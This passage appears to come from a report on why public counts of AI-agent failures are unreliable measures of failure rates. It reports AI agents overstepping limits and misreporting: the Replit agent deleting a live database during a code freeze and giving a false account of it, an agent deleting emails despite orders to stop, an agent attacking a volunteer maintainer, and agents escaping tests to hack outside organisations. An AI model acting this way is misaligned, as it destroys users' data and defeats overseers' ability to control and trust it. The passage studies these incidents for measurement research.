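
### How the Replit deletion became famous

The Replit case shows how easily a coding failure can get past the filters that keep failures out of catalogues. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then ran commands that deleted the live database. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had credentials for that database, which was used for both development and the public site.

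The failure was easy to notice because records were missing. The agent misreported what it had done, but the missing data contradicted its account. The deletion was also easy to attribute to the agent, because Lemkin had been working with it directly and had a record of the conversation. Lemkin posted about the deletion on X to a large audience in the software business, and Replit's chief executive confirmed it.

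The AI Incident Database then listed the incident on its *LLM-integrated code assistant* page as Incident 1152, dated 18 July 2025, with five reports. It names Lemkin, the users of SaaStr's database, and developers who use Replit for live systems as the affected parties. Kumar and colleagues list the incident in the Agent Incident Registry as AIR-2025-0061 and label the agent semi-autonomous.

Researchers often cite the same case. Kumar and colleagues open their paper with it, Al Hasan and Biswas use it to motivate theirs, and Wang and colleagues use it as a running example. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt it offline, which was possible partly because a software project is easy to copy. When the project's tests used the live database, current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the models wiped the records in none of the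 15 sessions. Someone who follows this literature will read about the same deletion repeatedly, and may think there were many deletions.

If a dental practice's agent wiped the reminder dates for 1,200 patients, the receptionist might notice months later that fewer people were coming in, and would probably blame the booking software. Even if the practice worked out what had happened, it would have no particular reason to tell anyone except the supplier. The practice could lose as much data as was lost in the Replit case, but the failure would be very unlikely to reach a catalogue.

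### Experienced users have different failures

Early adopters may be over-represented for reasons unrelated to coding. Even if every agent did the same work, experienced users would supervise their agents differently from newcomers, and different things would go wrong.

Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Yet experienced users also stepped in more often while the agent was working. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stop.)

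Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and intervening when something looks wrong. The most common reason for the interruptions Anthropic classified, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Other explanations for the trend are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked.

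Both habits affect which failures happen. With automatic approval, a bad command runs before anyone has read it, and the agent may take several more steps before the user intervenes. With step-by-step approval, the user can refuse the command and prevent the failure, but a newcomer may approve it without understanding it. Experienced users are therefore likely to have more runaway sequences of actions, and new users more mistaken approvals.

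Experience also affects which failures people notice. Suppose newcomers and experienced users each run 1,000 sessions, and in 10 of each group's sessions the agent proposes a harmful command. Among the newcomers, two of the commands run automatically and the users approve four of the other eight. Among the experienced users, four run automatically and the users approve two of the other six. Six harmful commands therefore run in each group. If the experienced users trace five of their six failures to the agent and the newcomers trace only two, the experienced users will have two and a half times as many failures to report, at the same failure rate. Apart from the two automatic-approval rates, these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the experience of the people who report failures matters as well as their occupation.

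### Coding agents are no longer only for coders

The users are changing, too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model was able to infer the user's occupation from about 70% of the sessions. Software and mathematical occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance. The fastest-growing groups outside software were management, sales and law.

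The type of work also changed, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19% and the combined share for data analysis and writing rising from about 10% to 20%. This makes the over-representation ratio harder to calculate. If Claude Code garbles a sales report, a catalogue sorted by product will list a coding failure, but a measure of exposure sorted by task will count the session as business analysis, so the session adds to coding's share of the record without adding to its share of use.

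Programmers' sessions with coding agents seem to fail about as often as other people's. In sessions that changed any code, 89% of those by people in software occupations achieved at least part of what the user wanted, compared with 88% for everyone else. If programmers supply most of the public reports about coding agents, it is probably because there are more of them or because they report more. A model judged success by reading the transcripts, and the figures leave out sessions that ran without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

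Skill at the task mattered more than occupation. Among sessions that ran into trouble, users who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic counted a session as abandoned only if it had failed and the agent had written no code. An abandoned session therefore adds no code to a repository, and a user who gives up is unlikely to file a bug report. Studies that start from GitHub will miss most of these failures, and will miss more as the tools spread to less experienced users.

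## Does a rise in reported failures mean that agents fail more often?

Not necessarily. Growth in a count of reports is the product of growth in the three factors behind it:

growth in reports = growth in exposure × growth in failure rate × growth in the chance of a report

Suppose agents run 1 million sessions in a month, 1% of them fail, and users report one failure in 1,000. That makes 10 reports. If there are 20 the next month, agents may be failing twice as often, people may be using them twice as much, or users may be twice as likely to report a failure. If the failure rate, usage and the share of failures reported each grow by a factor of 1.7, the number of reports grows by a factor of 4.9, the same rise that researchers found in posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026.

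### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers looked for posts in which users shared evidence of an AI system *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing goals its users or developers did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to what people wanted, such as deleting files against instructions. The study therefore includes some chatbots and leaves out many ordinary agent failures.

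| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 |
| Credible reports | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

The search matched posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model screened these posts and was instructed to let doubtful ones through. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the text and images of the remaining posts and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Reports that scored 5 or higher counted as credible.

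Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum needed to qualify. One scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it.

The team found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32 days. They compared this 4.9-fold rise with two other series from X. The number of posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479. In a regression over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month. After the team controlled for the two comparison series, the coefficient still implied growth of about 27% a month, far more than chance would produce.

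### Is the count itself sound?

The team tested the scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two expert reviewers scored 0.70 against each other, and Opus scored 0.77 against their consensus. That agreement is good, but 52 hand-picked posts are too few to reveal a rare error. If Opus wrongly accepted one in 500 of the screened posts, about 367 of the 895 credible reports would be false. Even so, errors at a constant rate would not explain the rise, because false reports would have grown only 1.7-fold, in line with the screened posts. Genuine reports must then have grown more than 4.9-fold.

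Duplicate reports were a bigger risk. One story, about an agent that deleted hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 reports. The team's software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and kind of action within 60 days. The team reviewed each group of three or more posts.

This review made at least one mistake. It counted five posts about Replit as five separate incidents, although by the paper's descriptions two posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of several agents' failures. The database is almost certainly the one Jason Lemkin lost in July 2025, because it held more than 1,200 executives' records and disappeared during a code freeze. The study therefore counts a failure from before its start date as a new incident in October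 and again in December. A few errors like this barely affect the 4.9, but they show that the series tracks when people post about failures, which can be months after the failures happen.

### How much of the rise could be extra use?

The two comparison series are good evidence that the rise is more than a general increase in talk about AI. But they do not control for growth in agent use, because they cover all kinds of AI, and most complaints about AI are probably not about agents.

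Suppose that in October there are 10,000 complaints, 9,500 about chatbots and 500 about agents. By March, chatbot use has grown by 15% and agent use has quadrupled, but both still fail and attract complaints at the same rate as before. Total complaints have risen by a factor of 1.3, to 12,925, while complaints about agents have quadrupled, to 2,000. The same shift toward agent use could explain why the share of screened posts that became distinct incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61%.

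Agent use grew very fast during the study. In a funding announcement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic said that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled between January and mid-February 2026 and that annualised revenue had more than doubled to over $2.5 billion. According to the website Amplifying, Anthropic also said that business subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year. Growth extended beyond Claude Code, since Anthropic found in its study of expertise that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. OpenClaw, the agent software behind both the Matplotlib attack and the deleted emails, came out only in November, so the first month's count can include few of its failures, if any.

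The number of users may understate exposure, because people also gave agents longer jobs. Between October and January, the longest one in 1,000 turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

The first and last months of the study are 120 days apart. For extra use alone to produce a 4.9-fold rise in reported failures, agent use would have had to double every 52 days. Claude Code's user base doubled in 42 days. If all agent use had grown at that pace throughout, it would have increased about sevenfold, and the failure rate would have fallen by about a third, assuming users were as likely to report failures as before. This probably overstates the improvement, because six weeks of one product's growth may not represent four months of the whole market, and Anthropic's figures leave out October to December.

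The table shows what the 4.9-fold rise would mean for the failure rate under different assumptions. A value of 1 means no change.

| Growth in agent use | Chance of a report unchanged | Chance of a report up 1.5 times | Chance of a report doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 times | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The top row is clearly wrong because agent use grew. The public figures are not enough to determine which of the remaining cells is right. Use probably at least doubled. If so, the other two factors, multiplied together, account for at most half the multiple by which reports rose.

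A little direct evidence suggests that agents were getting better. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These are expert users at the company that makes the product, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But the number of reports could quite possibly rise while each session becomes safer.

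Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the rise could reflect more capable models, wider adoption, different reporting habits or a change in how models tend to behave. They also say that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require counting the interactions in which it could have schemed but did not, which their method cannot do. They acknowledge that X over-represents technology professionals, that confidentiality stops many developers from posting, and that an agent that deletes a file may have misunderstood an instruction. Even so, they maintain that their data can indicate whether scheming is becoming more or less common. Whether they are right depends largely on how stable reporting is.

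### When a trend survives under-reporting

If users report one in every 1,000 failures in both October and March, the under-reporting cancels out when the two months are compared. This holds however small the reported share is, as long as it doesn't change. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for preferring trends to absolute counts.

Reports can also rise because the mix of failures changes. Suppose users report one in 100 deleted databases but only one in 10,000 false claims of success. If there are 1,000 failures of each kind, users file about 10 reports. If the mix shifts to 1,500 deletions and 500 false claims, they file about 15. Reports have risen by half, although the total number of failures is the same and users are as likely as before to report each kind.

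There are good reasons to doubt that reporting of agent failures is stable. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued its counts through its Loss of Control Observatory. The British newspaper Eastern Eye reports that the observatory can count an incident only after somebody notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X, and that most of the posts in 2026 came from software developers. News coverage can affect all three steps.

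For example, the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). That month, agents also made headlines by breaking out of their developers' tests and hacking other companies, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Developers who read those stories might well have looked harder at their coding agents' odd behaviour and posted screenshots more readily. Nobody has measured how large this effect was. The arrival of less experienced users could have reduced the number of reports, because they may be worse at recognising failures.

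June's count is harder to explain than July's. Its 158 incidents average about 5 a day, half the daily rate of February and March. Agent use is unlikely to have halved over the spring, and it would be strange for agents to become twice as reliable and then lose the improvement within a month. A change in reporting or in the observatory's methods is a more plausible explanation. The methods may well have changed, because InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) says the observatory regarded the latest two months as its highest on record, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 319. The article also relays the observatory's warning that its numbers depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to report incidents.

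The AI Incident Database grew at a nearly steady rate. Atherton (2025) lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025, or about 34 a month. The entry numbers in that round-up and in Atherton's later one imply about 36 a month from November to April, when the count on X was rising steeply. Someone could therefore cite the count on X to argue that agent failures were surging, or the database to argue that they weren't. But the database can grow only as fast as its contributors and editors work, so its steady growth isn't evidence that failures held steady.

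Reports can also generate more reports. The OECD's monitor recorded the coverage of July's increase as a separate incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). Counts can also jump when people start looking for failures. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, whereas a few months earlier the public had known of isolated cases.

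### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to deal with this. An analyst first writes a precise *monitoring question*, like the earlier one about Operator's unapproved purchases. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
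- Tier 2 combines partial sources into an estimate.
- Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is to abstain, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The trend is *escalating* if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and *mitigating* if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. If exposure is falling, the trend is *concentrating* when harm per use is rising and *receding* when it is falling too. The trend is *unclassifiable* if the evidence cannot establish these directions. Confidence in the result is the same as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

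Self-driving cars are the best example of dividing reports by use. US regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a rise of 1.9 times. The estimated distance driven rose 3.3 times, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's announcements and assumes that Waymo drives about 59% of all the miles, the midpoint of two estimates. Used alone, the two estimates give 2025 rates of roughly 4.4 and 7.5, both lower than the 2024 rate.

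The evidence for the team's example of chatbots and self-harm is much weaker. Besides individual cases, their search of the AI Incident Database found six broader entries for 2025. Two of these, one about an OpenAI statement and one about harmful chatbot personas, accounted for nearly all of the assessed total of 10,014 to 110,025 cases. To estimate that there were 4 million harmful conversations, the team started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that share to US users of all chatbots. They also used OpenAI's figures to estimate that the share of bad responses fell from about 60% to 8% during 2025.

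So a single company's disclosures far outweigh all the news entries combined and determine the direction of the trend. To allow for error, the team gave each estimate a range (from half to double, for the harm figures) and simulated many combinations. The trend was mitigating in 59% of the simulations, unclassifiable in 32% and escalating in 10%. That degree of uncertainty seems about right for evidence this thin, though the simulation cannot correct for any bias in OpenAI's own measurements.

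The team abstained on some questions. For example, they could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because nobody knows how many attacks the firms face and unsuccessful attacks mostly go unreported.

A monitoring question for agents might be, "Among coding-agent sessions with permission to delete files, how many per month deleted something the user wanted to keep?" The posts on X do not answer it, but they can show how much a verdict would depend on exposure. Suppose, generously, that the chance of a report was stable and that the 4.9-fold rise measures growth in harm. With the same margins of error as in the self-harm example, the team's formula gives "escalating" a weight of 81% if agent use doubled and 49% if it tripled. If use grew fivefold, the weight is about 1%, and the trend is almost certainly unclassifiable.

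Given the public evidence, it is best to withhold judgment on whether agents fail more often, too. Amplifying notes that Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's absolute number of weekly users. Measuring a trend in use requires only growth rates, so developers could publish a monthly index of agent sessions, with October 2025 set to 100, without disclosing totals. Analysts would still need a separate way to check whether users had become more willing to report failures.

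## What can model developers not see in their customers' deployments?

A developer's monthly index of agent sessions would cover only the sessions the developer can see. When another company builds an agent on the developer's model, the developer sees at most the model's part in each session, and sometimes nothing.

### One refund, five parties

Suppose a retailer handles refunds with an agent bought from a software company. The agent runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service from AWS. A customer who ordered a $40 kettle and a $140 coffee machine sends back the coffee machine and asks the agent to refund "the return". The agent refunds the kettle instead, without checking the warehouse's records. The payment system accepts the refund, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. Two weeks later, the customer notices that the refund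 is $100 short and complains. A support worker pays the difference and closes the ticket.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the evidence an investigator would want into three categories. *Activity logs* record the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning. *System documentation and access* covers how the developer trained the model, which version was running, what had changed since the previous version, and the means to run it again. *Tool information* covers what each tool allowed the agent to do and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

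These categories are meant for explaining an incident that somebody has already reported. A failure rate also requires knowing how each session turned out, so the table has an extra column for the outcome. Contracts differ, but the evidence about the refund might be divided like this:

| Party | Activity logs | System documentation and access | Tool information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | None | Training methods, model versions | None | None |
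| Cloud platform (AWS) | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days with some models, none with others | Model version and settings | Whatever appears in the prompts | None |
| Software company | Whole sessions | The agent's code, instructions and changes | Tools, permissions, error messages | The payment system accepted a refund |
| Retailer | Perhaps the chat | Its own settings and refund policy | Order, warehouse and payment records | The complaint and the extra $100 |
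| Customer | The chat | None | None | Which item went back and how much money arrived |

The customer knows that the refund was wrong but not why. The software company's log shows a plausible refund and a polite closing message, so the session looks like a success. The retailer could work out what happened by comparing the warehouse and payment records, but only if somebody reopens the ticket. The egg purchase would have been much easier to investigate because OpenAI made the model, ran the agent and, as Ezell and colleagues note, supplied the browser.

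Developers may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A customer who notices a wrong refund on the next month's card statement may therefore complain after the log has been deleted. Evidence of deliberate misuse lasts much longer than evidence of an ordinary mistake, so even a developer's own archive will over-represent misuse.

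Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describe similar gaps across the industry. Their report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with more than 250 participants. One paper they cite found that developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it to them. According to another, logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even within one company, logs may be scattered across systems that are hard to combine. The report collects what practitioners and researchers said and does not measure how common each problem is.

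### What a developer's API data leave out

If the software company used Anthropic's API instead of Bedrock, Anthropic would receive every request the agent made to the model. In its study of nearly a million tool calls from such requests, Anthropic listed what it could not see but did not calculate a failure rate. Anyone who tried to calculate one from the same data would face four problems.

Anthropic cannot reliably link requests into sessions, so each tool call in its sample includes the conversation up to that point but not what happened next. Suppose that in 1,000 refund sessions, the agent requests a wrong refund 20 times, then corrects 12 of them. In another 15 sessions, the request is right, but the payment system rejects it and the agent tells the customer that it went through. In total, 23 sessions fail, but an analyst judging each refund request alone would count 20 failures, including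 the 12 that the agent fixed. The count is too low here, but it could be too high if the agent corrected itself more often or the payment system rejected fewer refunds. Dividing by tool calls instead of sessions would lower the failure rate much further.

Labelling each request with its session would solve much of this problem. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing anonymised session identifiers with the logs, and Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on how to link requests without compromising privacy.

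Anthropic also cannot see whether a person checks the agent's work afterwards. If the agent proposes 200 wrong refunds and the retailer's staff stop 180 of them, only 20 reach customers. A failure rate should count all 200, but using that number to measure actual harm would overstate it tenfold. Without seeing the staff's review, Anthropic can also undercount failures, because staff can look up which item came back and catch errors that look fine in the conversation.

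Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. It calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound because Claude, which did the labelling, sometimes identified a human who wasn't there. But the estimates also leave out human reviews that Anthropic can't see, so the true share could be higher than 73%.

Test runs can distort measured failure rates because they look like real use. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its data ever took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Suppose 100,000 real sessions fail 1% of the time, and companies run another 10,000 tests designed to provoke failures, which fail 30% of the time. The combined rate is 3.6%, more than three times the real one. Routine tests that nearly always pass would lower the rate, but only slightly. If the 10,000 tests failed 0.1%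 of the time, the combined rate would be 0.9%. Tests therefore probably inflate the rate, especially for the most alarming kinds of failure.

Anthropic groups similar tool calls into clusters and leaves out any cluster with too few calls or too few customers. This protects customers' privacy, but it removes unusual uses from the results. A bank's claims agent could make a million calls and still be left out because only one customer uses it. If common tasks make up 95% of sessions and fail 2% of the time, and rare tasks fail 12% of the time, the true failure rate is 2.5%, but the remaining clusters would give 2%. It seems more likely that rare tasks fail more often than common ones, since fewer people have found and fixed the problems. If they fail less often, perhaps because specialists watch them closely, the results would overstate the failure rate.

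The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate measured from API data. To estimate it, an analyst would need to know at least how many requests were tests and how often agents corrected their own mistakes, and the builders and deployers are the ones who could find out.

### Deployments that reach no developer

With Bedrock, the model developer doesn't get even these partial data, because AWS does not share customers' prompts or the models' outputs with model developers, according to the Bedrock documentation page *Data retention*. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them itself, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses. If the refund agent ran on Opus 4.8, neither Anthropic nor AWS would have a record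 of the conversation about the coffee machine.

These deployments are also missing from Anthropic's research on how people use Claude. In its June usage report, Anthropic (2026) defines its API data as traffic "routed directly through Anthropic". The trade publication PPC Land points out that this traffic is separate from use through Bedrock or Google's equivalent, Vertex.

The terms on which a developer can see customer data can change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, according to security analysts at Securosis. AWS has since replaced that condition with its own review. If Anthropic had been publishing a monthly failure rate that included whatever Bedrock data it could get, these contract changes alone might have moved the rate twice in 2026.

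Developers also cannot see what some of their direct customers are doing. Ezell and colleagues describe zero-retention agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved customers. Under these agreements, the developer processes each request but does not store it unless required by law.

Developers can see even less of how their models are used when the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. If the retailer ran one on its own servers, the developer would receive none of the agent's requests and might not know that the agent existed. The developer would still have its training records, but the retailer and its software supplier would hold everything else. One participant in NIST's workshops said that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

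Sometimes the developer can see sessions that the deployer cannot. Rao and colleagues mention employees who have access to approved AI tools at work but use personal accounts for some tasks. If one of the retailer's support workers used a personal account to handle a customer's complaint, the developer would have a record of the session, but the retailer would not know about it.

Rao and colleagues do not estimate how much AI use falls into any of these groups, and the overall failure rate depends on that share. If the sessions a developer can see fail 2% of the time and the hidden ones fail 6% of the time, the overall rate is 2.4% when a tenth of sessions are hidden and 3.6% when four tenths are. The hidden sessions could also fail less often than the visible ones. Securosis says regulated companies and European organisations chose Bedrock because it kept their data away from developers.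 Such companies may give agents more delicate work, but they probably check it more carefully too.

### Developers see their own products and staff best

Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can follow a session from start to finish and report that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. For a survey in its June report, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions in Claude Code and its other products. It could not link answers to sessions for people who deal with a retailer's refund agent, because they are the retailer's customers and may not know which model the agent uses.

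To reduce random error, the survey left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period it covered. That is reasonable for a survey about work, but a failure rate based on the same people would miss anyone who gave up on Claude after one bad experience.

Developers can observe their own staff even more closely. In March 2026, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate testing, in tens of millions of internal coding sessions. Unlike catalogue entries, these figures can be used to estimate a rate. But an alert is not the same as a failure, and programmers at an AI company use agents very differently from a shopper seeking a $140 refund.

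Experience with AI probably improves people's results. PPC Land reports that Anthropic, using Claude as the judge, rated 73.1% of conversations successful among people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier, compared with 66.7% among newer users. The gap shrank to about 4 percentage points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model, the country and other differences. These figures include ordinary chats as well as agent sessions. Some of the remaining gap may be survivorship bias, because people who had poor results may have left within six months.

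If experience helps, a developer's staff should see fewer agent failures than most customers on the same task. But they may also take on harder tasks and try to make the agent fail, so their overall failure rate could be higher or lower than the public's. The kind of work also differs, because people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering.

Participants in NIST's workshops named the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as a major challenge for monitoring. Even careful studies of agents by model developers are open to this criticism. To find out how often a refund agent pays the wrong amount, someone would have to compare the retailer's warehouse and payment records with the agent's sessions, and retailers have little reason to publish the result.

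## Why do firms keep agent failures to themselves?

Suppose the retailer did compare its payment records with its agent's sessions and found that 2% of refunds were wrong. Publishing that figure would help other retailers choose an agent and help researchers estimate a failure rate. But the retailer would gain little, and would probably hear from customers who had not noticed that their refunds were too small.

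### What disclosure costs

The clearest evidence on lawsuits and regulators comes from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. By the end of September, OpenAI had been sued over the attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The plaintiff is a legal nonprofit, not Hugging Face, so a firm that discloses a failure may be sued by someone other than the victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a California law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

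In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The investigations may come to nothing, because the AI Act exempts research and lawyers dispute whether it covers accidents during tests.

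OpenAI had little choice about disclosure, because Hugging Face had been hacked and would want to know who did it. Anthropic, however, found its incidents by searching about 141,000 of its own transcripts. It might have avoided the inquiry if it had not looked, and lawyers at other companies probably see that as a reason not to search.

Lawyers also worry about *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. A log of agent failures, kept to help engineers fix them, could become evidence that the company knew about a problem. There is no good study of how this affects companies that run agents, but there is one of companies responding to cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others, found that lawyers often limited what investigators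 wrote down and who inside the company could read it, to keep findings out of court. If the same happens with agents, some failures will go unrecorded even in the company's own files.

Insurance adds to the secrecy, because insurers often send a client that has had a breach to the same lawyers. An insurer may also ask about past incidents before it sets a premium, which gives the client a reason to keep its list of incidents short. It is unknown how much a record of agent failures raises premiums.

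The evidence on reputation also comes mostly from cyberattacks. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later exposed. In the month the news came out, share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for withheld ones. The study attributes the difference to managers hiding the more serious attacks, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment. Either way, hiding an attack looks like a mistake if it is later exposed, but the data necessarily leave out the attacks that companies succeeded in hiding.

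Disclosure can also start an argument about the company's account of what happened, which the company would avoid by never mentioning the incident. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had misaligned goals. It later retracted the letter. A critic then included the letter in a list of the company's failings, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints, and chief executive Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better.

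### Good reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects other people. A full account of how an agent mishandled an insurance claim could reveal the claimant's medical history, and a supplier may have promised its customers confidentiality. Contracts can also protect the supplier. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests without permission. Nobody appears to have counted how many agent contracts contain a similar term.

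A detailed report can also help attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, a study of previously unknown weaknesses in ordinary software, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) found that attacks using a weakness increased by up to 100,000 times after its public disclosure. That is a strong argument for fixing a problem before describing it. With agents the wait could be long, because developers have no complete fix for some weaknesses, such as an agent's tendency to follow instructions that attackers hide in web pages.

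Companies also want to keep useful information from competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence concerned research methods and productivity. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold failures, since a competitor learns little from hearing that an agent issued a refund by mistake.

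None of these reasons justifies withholding a simple count. A firm could report, for example, that its agent handled 400,000 refunds last year and got 8,000 wrong without identifying any customer or helping an attacker, although a plaintiff's lawyer might use the figure against the firm.

### The 48% who didn't tell the board

Some failures never reach the executives who would decide whether to publish them. One statistic often cited as evidence comes from a 2025 survey by VikingCloud, which sells security services. VikingCloud reported in a Business Wire press release that 48% of cybersecurity leaders had failed to tell their executive leadership or board about a material incident in the past year. Of those leaders, 86% had withheld more than one incident, or about 41% of all respondents.

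The website World of Software then reported the figure under the headline *48% of Cybersecurity Bosses Failed to Report a Breach This Year* (2025), which VikingCloud repeats on its own news page. The headline does not mention leadership or boards, so a reader could easily assume that the bosses had failed to tell regulators or customers, which the survey does not show.

The 48% in VikingCloud's survey is the share of leaders who admitted withholding incidents, not the share of incidents withheld. If 100 leaders each had ten material incidents in a year and 48 of them withheld two each, they would have withheld 96 of 1,000 incidents, or just under 10%. The survey also relies on people admitting to something they could be fired for, and VikingCloud benefits if security looks bad. The survey was not about AI agents.

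The reasons respondents gave are more useful than the percentage. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the most common were fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or brought regulatory consequences (44%) and fear that leaders would respond with punishment (40%). An operations manager who championed a refund agent has the same reasons to keep quiet about its mistakes, so the retailer's board could truthfully say that it knew of no problems.

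### When silence should count as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that this secrecy should end on its own. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. They assume that a seller knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost, that the seller can stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers know all this.

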